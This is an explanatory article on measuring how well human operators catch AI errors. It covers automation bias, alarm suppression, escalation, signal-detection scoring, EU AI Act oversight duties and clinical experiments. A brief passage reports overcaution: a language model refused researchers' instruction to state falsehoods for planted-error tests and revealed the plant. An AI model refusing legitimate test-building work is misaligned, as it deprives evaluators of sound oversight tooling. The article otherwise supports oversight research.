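# Testing whether operators catch AI errors: measuring automation bias, alarm suppression and escalation under realistic workload

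## What goes wrong when people supervise AI systems

Human oversight of AI means putting a person, called the operator, in charge of an automated system, with the power to accept, correct, stop or escalate what the system does. Hospitals, employers, banks and police forces rely on operators to notice when the system is wrong. Since long before current AI, psychologists and engineers have studied whether operators do notice, mostly in cockpits and control rooms. Much of what goes wrong there involves automation bias, alarm suppression or failed escalation.

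All three can occur in one ordinary shift. A hospital pharmacist, for example, might work from four in the afternoon until midnight. An AI system reads each patient's record and proposes a dose, which she approves or changes. A separate program raises an alarm when two medicines may interact. She can call an on-call specialist about anything beyond her competence.

At five she approves the AI's dose of a blood thinner. The patient's kidney results, one click away, show that the dose is too high. An hour later the AI passes two orders that both contain paracetamol, one of them under a brand name, and she passes them too. Meanwhile, interaction alarms go off every few minutes, nearly all for combinations the doctors chose on purpose. At seven she sets the program to hide the lower-priority alarms. At nine a high-priority alarm appears about an antibiotic and the blood thinner warfarin, and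 she dismisses it without reading it. Near eleven an order for a premature baby looks wrong to her, but she isn't sure, the specialist was curt with her last week, and twenty orders are waiting. She leaves a message asking the specialist to have a look when possible, but doesn't mention the dose or give a deadline. A nurse gives the baby the medicine at half past eleven.

The first two mistakes are examples of automation bias, which means giving an automated system's output, or its silence, more weight than the evidence warrants. With the blood thinner she made a commission error, which means following automated advice that is wrong. With the doubled paracetamol she made an omission error, which means missing a problem because the system had not flagged it. Complacency is the related habit of checking a system less than its error rate and the stakes require. An operator can be complacent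 all evening without anything going wrong. Opening the kidney results for one order in thirty may be reasonable for cough syrup but complacent for blood thinners.

Hiding the low-priority alarms was alarm suppression, which is any setting or act, by the system's logic or the operator, that keeps an alarm from the operator's attention. Clicking away the warfarin alarm was alarm neglect, which is seeing or acknowledging an alarm without investigating or acting on it. Testers have to look for suppression in the settings, because a suppressed alarm leaves no response to time. Neglect does appear in the log, but as a click that looks just like a response.

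Escalation means passing a problem, in time and with the right information, to someone with the authority or skill to handle it. The pharmacist passed the problem on too late and with too little information. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes other ways escalation can fail. A system may register high uncertainty but carry on because nobody built a way to hand the case to a person. Operators with a formal right to override may hold back for fear that the system will prove right. Or the problem may reach only people who have no power to act on it. When the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40 per cent of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory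 group had no power to change the algorithm.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) presents a framework that shows one way to organise who receives and responds to reports of problems. Its worked example is a system that transcribes what applicants say and evaluates them, but makes more transcription errors for some applicants than for others. The person handling the application can ignore the AI's evaluation, judge the applicant independently and report the problem. People in a second role monitor the whole system, and can warn the others and stop the evaluation module. A compliance team can do the same and propose repairs. Whoever spots the problem can therefore act on it directly as well as tell the others.

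Workload, the total demand that an operator's tasks place on limited time and attention, affects everything on that shift. Philosophers and human-factors researchers disagree on how to count errors that come from overload. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that an error made under an unreasonable workload can fall outside the concept, since the operator had no real chance to check. That rule is sensible for assigning blame but poor for a safety test, because a missed dosing error reaches the patient whether or not the operator had time to catch it. A tester does better to score the error, record the workload, and see whether the error goes away when the workload drops. It may persist, since Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found automation bias in single-task work, such as reading computer-interpreted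 heart traces, where nothing competed for the operator's attention.

### Too much trust and too little

The pharmacist trusted the AI too much and the alarms too little within a few hours. She had learned to do both from experience, because the dose proposals had been right for months and the alarms had been wrong all evening. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used the term "disuse" for too little trust, when operators leave reliable automation unused because they think it is less reliable than it is. More recent work on "algorithm aversion" describes people who discount an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even where it outperforms human judgment.

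This is a problem for any single measure of trust. If asked how far she trusts "the system", the pharmacist may well give a middling answer that describes neither how she handles doses nor how she handles alarms. A campaign urging staff to be more sceptical might improve her handling of doses but worsen her handling of alarms. So a test has to score the two separately. It also has to count the sound outputs that an operator wrongly rejects, since someone who rejects everything will catch every error. Signal detection theory supplies the measures for this.

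### Where the ideas come from

"Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes the underlying problem. Designers automate what they can and leave operators to do the rest and monitor the machine, which is tiring. Operators no longer practise the work every day, yet must take over at the rare moments when it is hardest. They need more training than people who do the job by hand, but usually get less. Bainbridge was writing about industrial processes, but a later study of doctors who perform colonoscopies raised the same concern about AI.

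Aviation researchers named automation bias and produced the first striking figures on it. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulator study by Mosier and others in which an automated checklist, during an engine fire, wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of the pilots did so, despite contrary evidence from their other instruments, compared with a quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist. Without that comparison, one would blame the automation for all of the errors. In 1998 Mosier and colleagues defined automation bias as the errors that follow when people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In that study, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than novices.

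Skitka, Mosier and Burdick argued in 2000 that automation bias comes mainly from operators saving effort, and found only a weak link between commission errors and a belief that computers decide better. In a 2010 synthesis of research on automation bias and complacency, Parasuraman and Manzey traced both to overtrust, conscious or not. According to them, automation bias is worse when an aid recommends a specific action rather than only supporting the analysis, and when it doesn't indicate its confidence in each case. Workload, time pressure and how an organisation divides accountability also affect it.

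Testers need to know which kind of automation bias led to an error. Jovchevski and colleagues call the bias weak when the operator never looks at the contrary evidence, and strong when the operator looks and follows the system anyway. A case in their account of the 2003 Iraq war fits the strong kind. US Army Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The operators had acted on the system's threat classification although they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. Requiring operators to open the evidence would help with weak bias but might do little for strong bias. To tell the two apart, testers need a log of what the operator opened before deciding.

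Both kinds of error can occur only when the operator could have found contrary evidence. If the kidney results had not yet come back from the laboratory, approving the dose would have been bad luck. An error planted in a test must therefore leave evidence that a careful operator could find.

### Four kinds of supervision

Supervising an AI can mean quite different jobs, and a good result in one says little about the others.

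The pharmacist approving doses reviews each output and makes a decision on every case. This is the easiest job to test, since testers can put known errors among the cases and count how many the operator catches. The main danger is the commission error, because a proposed answer is always on the screen before the operator has formed a view.

Operators who monitor a process that runs by itself have nothing to do most of the time. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) gives the example of staff who watch patients' conversations with a mental-health chatbot for signs of danger, such as talk of suicide. Failures in this kind of work are usually omissions, and the tester has to measure both whether operators notice a problem and how long they take to notice it.

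When operators rely on alarms, the machine's alerts determine when they check for a problem. How operators respond depends heavily on how often earlier alarms were false, so a test with ten alarms, all genuine, will make every operator look better than they are. The tester also has to track what happens after the operator acknowledges an alarm. Some of the test problems should set off no alarm, to show what the operator does when the alarm system itself fails.

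The newest job is approving the actions of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, such as changing files or sending payments, and may stop to ask permission. This resembles output review, but the operator often sees one proposed action without the steps that led to it, and a series of approvals that each look harmless can add up to a harmful result. Requests can also be so frequent and so routinely harmless that they start to have the same effect as false alarms. A fair test would plant errors that are visible only across several steps and present requests at the rate the operator faces in real work.

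A draft European standard on human oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), published in Germany by the national standards institute, DIN, makes similar distinctions. It has separate headings for retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring, but none for approving agents' actions.

### What European law requires

Measuring whether operators catch AI errors has become more pressing because lawmakers now rely on them to do so. The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. In the European Commission's text of the Act, *Article 14* requires providers, the companies that develop a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Operators must be able to detect anomalies, override the output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. For remote biometric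 identification, two people must in most cases verify each match separately. *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It also creates what amounts to a statutory duty to escalate. If deployers have reason to think that using the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

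Neither article sets a test of whether operators catch errors, a minimum share of errors they must catch, or an interval for checking. A company also cannot avoid the duties by pointing to a human in the loop because, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the Commission's guidelines state that human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk.

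As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed them in July, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A broader duty on staff "AI literacy" already applies, in a weaker form than before. Companies must take measures to support literacy but need not guarantee any specific level, according to the new wording reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

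Lawyers disagree about how much Article 14 of the AI Act demands. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that a provider can't satisfy the words "remain aware" just by putting a warning in the manual, because the article requires effective oversight, and that requirement would be meaningless if the provider never checked whether the warning worked. They also note that the Act names automation bias only among the provider's duties, although the deployer controls workload, training and many of its other causes. They would therefore read the deployer's duty to supply competent staff as covering automation bias.

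Enforcement is harder still, because a single decision rarely proves bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier explain. Re-enacting a past case as an experiment would probably cost too much, so courts would have to rely on expert witnesses and on records such as the time an operator spent per decision. Sometimes nobody knows the right answer. For example, a provider might promise that its hiring system will select every group at no less than 80 per cent of the rate of the most successful group. If ten men and ten women apply and the system picks four men and three women, the women's rate is 75 per cent of the men's, which breaks the promise. But the difference is one person, and the employer may reasonably judge the outcome fair, so it is unclear whether an operator who let the list through missed an error.

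Part of this difficulty is specific to lawsuits about past decisions. A test with planted errors avoids the problem of proof because it supplies many decisions, each with a known right answer. Someone still has to decide what counts as fair before the test begins. The test also doesn't establish what level of performance is good enough, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) notes that there is no agreed threshold. Laux and Ruschemeier also warn about under-reliance. If the law addresses only over-reliance, providers have a reason to design systems that cast doubt on their own outputs. Operators will then overturn sound decisions, and some of the harm will fall on the people those decisions affect.

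*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of ways to test compliance, from simple checklists to expensive empirical studies of whether oversight works. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) illustrates the checklist approach by turning Article 14 into questions for employers, such as whether more than one person oversees each case and whether overseers know the risks of automation bias. The pharmacist's hospital could answer yes to both questions, and the events of that evening could still have happened.

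*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) calls for data on how often operators reject or correct outputs, why, and how long they take. It adds that a high correction rate does not by itself mean good oversight. If ten outputs in a hundred are wrong, an operator with a 10 per cent correction rate may have caught every error, or may have spoiled ten sound outputs and caught none.

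Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement empirically could be the "gold standard", but expect little appetite for requiring it because of the cost. The draft standard goes at least some way in that direction, with one clause on awareness of automation bias and another headed "Testing for automation bias". Its public enquiry ran until 7 October 2026, according to DIN. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that such standards help providers show that they comply with the Act. However, the hospital that decides how many orders one pharmacist handles in an evening is a deployer, not a provider.

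## Specifying the errors and scoring how well operators catch them

A test of whether operators catch errors must define the error precisely enough for two people to mark the results the same way. For the pharmacist, the error might be a blood-thinner dose at least 50% above what the patient's kidneys can handle; "dosing mistakes" would be too vague. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, advise organisations to specify the class of errors, when someone must detect them, and what information the reviewers will have. Someone also has to decide the right answers.

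Natural errors are often too rare to fill a test, so testers plant known ones, called seeded errors, among cases that someone has already verified. The results hold only for the classes of error that the testers planted. For example, a pharmacist who finds every kidney-related overdose may still miss a doubled dose of paracetamol.

The deadline for catching an error should be the last moment when catching it would still prevent the harm. If the pharmacist realises her mistake after the nurse has given the medicine, the tester should count a miss. Testers have to set this rule in advance, because the usual detection scores don't depend on when the operator catches an error.

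The evidence should be as hard to reach in the test as it is at work. If the kidney results are normally one click away, the test shouldn't put them on the main screen. The tester also has to decide which other software operators may use. In trials described in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a current language model given drafts containing errors and the source material corrected every error in all 15 runs. An operator who can paste a case into such a model might get a perfect score without checking anything.

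The right answers should come from people who have seen neither the AI's output nor the operator's decision, since the AI could mislead them too. The best evidence is independent of anyone's reading of the case. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, used chest X-rays from patients who had also had a CT scan within two weeks, and a biopsy had confirmed every cancer. Often no such proof exists. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had the most reliable type of scan for only one of their twenty patients, so two senior neuroradiologists independently reviewed all twenty and agreed on every one. When experts can't agree, the tester can drop the case or have a named person rule on it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends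 recording each ruling as a principle for marking later cases.

Planting errors can be awkward when the AI is a language model. In that paper, the test's developers instructed their model to state a falsehood, but it refused and sometimes explained why, which revealed the plant. They now use code to insert errors after the model has replied. They also put true but surprising statements beside the false ones. A pharmacy test could likewise include unusually high doses that a specialist had good reason to order. Without such orders, operators could catch the planted errors just by stopping anything unusual.

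### Hit rates, sensitivity and the criterion

The hit rate, the share of real errors that the operator catches, is inadequate as the only score because an operator who rejected every order would get 100 per cent. Hofer and Schwaninger write in *Reliable and Valid Measures of Threat Detection Performance in X-ray Screening* that many airport screeners rejected bags at the slightest doubt after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The screeners caught more threats but also stopped more harmless bags, and their ability to tell the two apart stayed about the same.

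Testers therefore need the false-alarm rate as well, which is the share of sound cases that the operator wrongly marks as faulty. Signal detection theory combines the two rates. It assumes that every case gives the operator some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Faulty cases give more on average, but both kinds vary, so their two bell curves overlap. The operator calls a case faulty when the evidence passes a cut-off. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in standard deviations:

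d' = z(H) − z(F)

H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(95%) is 1.645 and z(5%) is −1.645. Someone who guesses has a d' of 0, and a d' of 5 is close to perfect.

The criterion, c, measures how much evidence someone needs before calling a case faulty:

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A criterion of zero is neutral. An operator with a positive criterion needs a lot of evidence before flagging an error, while one with a negative criterion needs only a slight suspicion.

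Suppose that Ana catches 95 per cent of faulty orders but also stops half of the sound ones, while Ben catches 50 per cent of faulty orders and stops 5 per cent of the sound ones. Ana's hit rate is far better, but both have a d' of 1.645 and differ only in their criteria, −0.82 for Ana and +0.82 for Ben. Under the model, Ben would get Ana's results if he became as suspicious as she is. More training in pharmacology might not help him if his problem is that he hesitates to stop an order.

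The right criterion depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If one order in twenty is faulty, a neutral criterion is best when a miss does 19 times as much harm as a needless stop, because there are 19 sound orders for every faulty one. If a miss does more harm than that, the operator should be more suspicious.

The formula for d' gives no finite value when the hit rate or false-alarm rate is 0 or 100 per cent, because z is infinite at those rates. The usual remedy is to add half a case to the number of hits and one to the number of faulty cases, and to add the same amounts to the number of false alarms and the number of sound cases. An operator who rejects all of 100 faulty and 100 sound cases then has an adjusted rate of 99.5 per cent for both hits and false alarms, and a d' of zero.

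### How far wrong advice changes decisions

A low d' doesn't show whether the AI's advice caused the mistakes. For that, a tester needs the unaided baseline, which is performance on the same kind of case without the AI's advice. It gives two measures of bias:

commission bias = rate of a given mistake when the AI wrongly advises it − rate of the same mistake without advice

omission bias = miss rate when the aid is silent − miss rate without the aid

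The study by Bernstein and colleagues shows why it matters to subtract the error rate without AI. Five radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, and decided who needed a follow-up scan. They had no AI in the first session, but in the other three they saw sham AI results, which the researchers had made wrong for twelve patients. In one condition, the radiologists asked for follow-up in 86.0 per cent of readings where the sham AI had labelled a healthy patient abnormal. But they had also done so in 51.4 per cent of readings of the same X-rays without AI, so the commission bias was 34.6 percentage points.

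In the same condition, when the sham AI labelled a cancer "Normal", misses rose from 2.7 to 33.0 per cent. This too was a commission error, because the radiologists followed an explicit statement. For omission errors, Bernstein and colleagues cite an earlier mammography study by Alberdi and others, in which readers recognised 46 per cent of certain cancers without software but only 21 per cent when the software had missed them, an omission bias of 25 points. However, Alberdi's study used different readers in each group, so differences in skill may explain some of the gap.

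To measure both omission and commission bias, a test needs targets that the software misses and clean cases that it wrongly marks. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, had volunteers search 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer. Of the 100 cancers, the software marked 60 correctly, marked the wrong place on the image for 20 and left 20 unmarked. It also marked 225 of the 900 clean images. A tester can use the miss rate on the unmarked cancers to measure omission bias, and the error rate on the marked clean images to measure commission bias. A session with the software switched off would provide the baselines.

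Some designs cannot measure every type of error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the US Military Academy with the general public, but could not measure omission errors because participants never had a chance to act without advice. It found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice, so a tester who counted only accepted incorrect advice would have missed the more common error.

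Another approach is to ask for a judgment before showing the advice and then count the changes. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' estimates, wrong AI advice led pathologists to abandon a correct first judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 per cent. Correct advice led them to correct a wrong one in 29. The 7 per cent is hard to compare with other results because the 560 include assessments where the AI was right and so could not have misled anyone. If the AI had been wrong half as often, the figure would probably have been about half as large, even if the pathologists were just as likely to follow wrong advice. Dividing by the number of cases in which the first judgment was right and the advice wrong would be more informative.

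An operator can have a large bias score without relying on the aid too much, because the absence of an alert from a good aid is evidence that the case is sound. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculate the best cut-offs for an operator and an aid that each have a d' of 1, when half the cases are faulty and a miss counts as twice as bad as a false alarm. With those cut-offs, an ideal operator would miss about 12 per cent of errors without the aid, but 43 per cent of the errors for which the aid gave no alert. This operator would have an omission bias of 31 percentage points despite weighing the evidence perfectly. Over all cases, the operator would miss about as many errors with the aid as without it, and the false-alarm rate would fall from 58 to 45 per cent.

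The same trade-off appears among real radiologists. Kim and colleagues had nine of them look for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless spot, the three least experienced recommended a follow-up MRI scan in 21 of 30 readings, compared with 9 of 30 without AI. But AI also raised the share of real aneurysms they found from 69 to 100 per cent. The very experienced readers showed no significant change on either measure. To judge whether the least experienced readers trusted the AI too much, we need to know how well they and the AI could have done together.

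### Comparing operators with what they could achieve

Gan and Gan supply such a benchmark, as part of a larger model of how checking skills fade. In their model the operator and an automated checker contribute independent evidence about each case. Independent evidence adds up in the same way as repeated measurements, which become more precise when averaged. Since d' grows with the square root of that precision, it is the squares of d' that add:

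d'² of operators with the checker = d'² of operators alone + d'² of the checker alone

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses the square root of the same sum as an upper limit on joint performance.

To apply the equation, testers give operators new cases, some with the checker and some without it, and calculate d' for each condition. They also calculate d' for the checker's own output on the same cases. The increase in d'² when operators have the checker measures how much it adds for these operators, and the checker's own d'² measures how much it could add.

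In Gan and Gan's illustration, which uses simulated figures, operators detect 50.0 per cent of errors without the checker and 91.1 per cent with it, both at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Their d' is 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645, without the checker and 2.993 with it. The squares of these values are 2.71 and 8.96, a difference of 6.25. The checker's own d' is 2.5, whose square is also 6.25, so the operators use all the information it provides.

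Now suppose that a real test gave an aided d' of only 2.6. The table compares this invented result with the illustration.

| Who checks | Errors caught at 5% false alarms | d' | d'² |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without training for the task | 12.6% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Trained operators alone | 50.0% | 1.645 | 2.71 |
| Checker alone | 80.4% | 2.50 | 6.25 |
| Operators with the checker, using all its evidence | 91.1% | 2.993 | 8.96 |
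| Operators with the checker, invented result | 83.0% | 2.60 | 6.76 |

The checker now adds 4.05 (6.76 − 2.71) instead of 6.25, so about a third of its contribution is lost. A simple comparison with and without the checker would show only that the operators still do much better with it than alone. But they catch only 83 per cent of errors, while the checker by itself would catch 80 per cent.

One explanation for the shortfall is that operators may be deferring to the checker, letting errors through because it passed them, including some they would have caught alone. High omission or commission bias would support this.

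Another possibility is that the same cases are difficult for both the operators and the checker, which leaves the checker less to add. In the same bell-curve model, a correlation of about 0.4 between the random errors in their evidence would by itself reduce the best possible d' to 2.6, and the operators would then be doing as well as anyone could. Testers can use the unaided results to see whether operators tend to miss the same errors as the checker.

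Operators may also give the checker too little weight. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) asked volunteers to judge whether images had more orange or more blue dots, with help from an aid that was right 93 per cent of the time (d' = 3). The researchers generated the aid's errors independently of the volunteers', so overlapping errors could not explain a shortfall. The aid raised the volunteers' d' by about 0.5 but left it about 1.0 below the ideal. The volunteers leaned towards the aid's answers, but too little, and would have done better by copying them.

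Such inefficient use of an aid seems to be common. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) found something similar when people compared faces. According to *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (2021), people come close to the ideal when an aid is barely better than chance and fall further short as it becomes more reliable. By these standards the invented operators, only 0.39 below the ideal, are doing rather well. Their shortfall alone does not prove automation bias, and judging that also requires the bias measures.

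### When the assumptions fail

The benchmark assumes that the checker reports a graded score, such as a probability of error. Many checkers only pass or flag a case, which throws information away. Meyer and Kuchar estimate the best possible result with such a checker as:

d' = √(d'_H² + d'_A² − 0.3 × d'_H × d'_A)

Here d'_H is the operator's own sensitivity and d'_A is the aid's. For the example, the formula gives 2.78 instead of 2.99. More than half of the missing 2.20 in d'² would then come from the design of the checker, and retraining the operators could not recover that part. By the same formula, a person with a d' of 1 who supervises an aid with a d' of 2 can add very little, since the best joint d' is about 2.06.

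The operator and the checker are not independent whenever both rely on the same faulty source. If the kidney results in the hospital's database belong to another patient, they will both approve the wrong dose. Gan and Gan acknowledge that the squares no longer add in such cases. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) treats the correlation between human and AI errors as central to whether a team can beat its better member.

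The formula for d' also assumes that the evidence varies as much among sound cases as among faulty ones, which is doubtful when some errors are glaring and others subtle. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, tested this by telling professional airport screeners, on some trials, to pass a bag only if they recognised every object in it as harmless. Among screeners who became more suspicious, the hit rate for familiar threats rose from 79 to 90 per cent and the false alarm rate from 9 to 25 per cent. Their d' fell from 2.25 to 2.01, although nothing suggests that they had become worse at the job, and eye-tracking showed no significant change in how often they looked at the threats.

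The remedy is a version of d' that allows for unequal variation:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here, s is the standard deviation of the evidence from sound cases divided by that of the evidence from faulty ones. When s is 1, the formula reduces to d'. Among the screeners, s was about 0.5 to 0.6, and with s set to 0.6 their score hardly changed, from 2.03 to 2.08. With the same s, Ana and Ben are no longer equal: Ana scores 2.0 and Ben 1.2, so Ben does have something to learn.

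To estimate s, testers can ask operators how confident they are in each decision. Each confidence level gives a separate cut-off with its own hit rate and false-alarm rate, and testers can estimate s from how these rates change together. When there are no confidence ratings, Sterchi and colleagues recommend always reporting d_a, with s set to 0.5, alongside d'. They warn that 0.5 may not suit every task, especially one in which people perform poorly. Hofer and Schwaninger had earlier recommended supplementing d' with A', which needs no explicit assumption about bell curves. But A' also fell when the screeners became more suspicious, so it does not solve the problem.

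### How many cases a test needs

Even when every assumption holds, a small test gives a rough answer. The usual approximation for the standard error of d', its typical sampling error, is:

SE(d') = √( H(1 − H) / [n_E × φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [n_S × φ(z(F))²] )

Here n_E is the number of faulty cases in the test, n_S is the number of sound ones, and φ is the height of the standard bell curve at the given point. With 100 cases of each kind, an unaided hit rate of 50 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the two terms are 0.016 and 0.045, and the standard error is about 0.25. The 95 per cent range for d' is therefore about 1.16 to 2.13. If the false-alarm rate stays at 5 per cent, that range corresponds to catching between just under a third and just over two thirds of errors.

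Most of the uncertainty comes from the sound cases, because the operator wrongly stops only about five of them. That count could easily be three or seven, and d' differs by 0.4 between the two. Gan and Gan calculate that using 400 sound cases instead of 100 cuts the standard error to 0.16. Adding sound cases also makes the test more realistic, since faulty cases rarely make up half of anyone's work. Kunar cites an experiment by Wolfe and others in which people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did.

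How large a test should be depends on the question. If a hospital requires its pharmacists, working without the checker, to catch 90 per cent of errors with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, they need a d' of 2.93, or a d'² of 8.56. The operators in the example have a d'² of 2.71. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, the standard error of that figure is about 0.8, so a test of this size is more than large enough to show that they fall short.

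The same test could not establish the shortfall in the invented result. Measuring the shortfall takes three scores (operators alone, operators with the checker, and the checker alone), each with its own sampling error. If those errors are independent, the shortfall of 2.20 has a standard error of about 2.0, so it could easily be due to chance. Using 400 faulty and 400 sound cases for each score would halve the standard error to about 1.0, just enough to suggest a real shortfall. If the checker only passes or flags cases, the unexplained part of the shortfall is about 0.96, and a convincing test would need well over a thousand cases of each kind.

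The bias measures need many cases as well. If one operator misses 30 per cent of 20 errors that the aid didn't flag, that rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, before counting the uncertainty in the baseline. Pooling several operators' results gives a better estimate for the group, but doesn't show which of them needs help.

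## Isolating automation bias in controlled experiments

A bias score is the difference between two conditions, so it depends heavily on which conditions the experimenter compares. Suppose a hospital gives the same hundred orders to four groups of pharmacists, and each order has one tempting overdose. The AI proposes the right dose to the first group, the second group gets no proposal, a colleague proposes the overdose to the third group in a note, and the AI proposes the overdose to the fourth group. The results in this table are invented.

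| What the pharmacists see | Orders in which they choose the overdose | Gap between this and the AI's wrong proposal |
|---|---|---|
| AI proposes the overdose | 55% | – |
| Colleague proposes the overdose | 45% | 10 points |
| No proposal | 20% | 35 points |
| AI proposes the right dose | 5% | 50 points |

Published experiments report all three kinds of gap. The 50-point gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the help from right advice. The 35-point gap is the harm alone, which is commission bias. The 10-point gap is the part that depends on the advice coming from a machine.

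### Wrong advice against right advice

The best-known experiment on AI advice in radiology measured the largest of these gaps. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. A purported AI suggested a category for each one. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

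Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7 per cent of mammograms when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The share fell from 81.3 to 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent for very experienced ones. The very experienced group had only five members, against eleven in each of the others, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

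Nobody in the experiment read a mammogram without an AI suggestion, so the 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists can't be split into harm from wrong suggestions and help from right ones. If they would have scored 60 per cent unaided, wrong suggestions lowered their score by 40 points and right ones raised it by 20. If they would have scored 75 per cent, nearly all of the gap is harm. The help may have been considerable, because all three groups scored about 80 per cent with right suggestions. Fifteen years of practice should make some difference, so the AI was probably raising the novices' scores.

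Kim and colleagues, who did have unaided readings of the brain scans, found no such harm among very experienced readers. Moderately experienced readers were in between. When the AI had marked a harmless spot, they called the scan unremarkable in 14 of 30 readings, down from 18 without the AI. These numbers are small and don't establish that experience protects readers.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial that applied the comparison of right and wrong advice to large language models. The researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations.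 The other half received recommendations into which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. Three other physicians scored the reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in.

Physicians who received unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, and those whose recommendations included errors scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95 per cent range from 8.3 to 19.7. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second.

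These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases contained no planted error. If the physicians did as well on those cases as the first group, their scores on the three cases with planted errors must have fallen by about 23 points, not 11.6. Some physicians also never saw the errors, since about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Letting people ignore the AI makes a test more like ordinary work, but the tester then needs to log who opened which recommendation.

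The trial can't show that AI training is ineffective because it had no untrained physicians for comparison, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis. Training did not prevent the effect, but it could have reduced it substantially. Testing a remedy requires a randomised trial of the remedy itself, such as the 72-physician trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

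Experiments on omission errors need cases that the AI wrongly fails to flag. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the median reader found 71 per cent when working alone but 39 per cent with the AI, an omission bias of 32 points. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* adds that readers looked at these cases less often and for less time. This looks like the weak kind of automation bias, in which the operator never properly examines the contrary evidence. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had ten readers and deliberately included many AI errors, but few other experiments show where operators directed their attention.

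### Same advice, different label

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that a trial like the one in Pakistan shows the effect of wrong information, whatever its source. A mistaken colleague or a misprinted textbook might have misled the physicians just as badly, and the trial had no comparison group that could rule this out.

Some evidence supports their view. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

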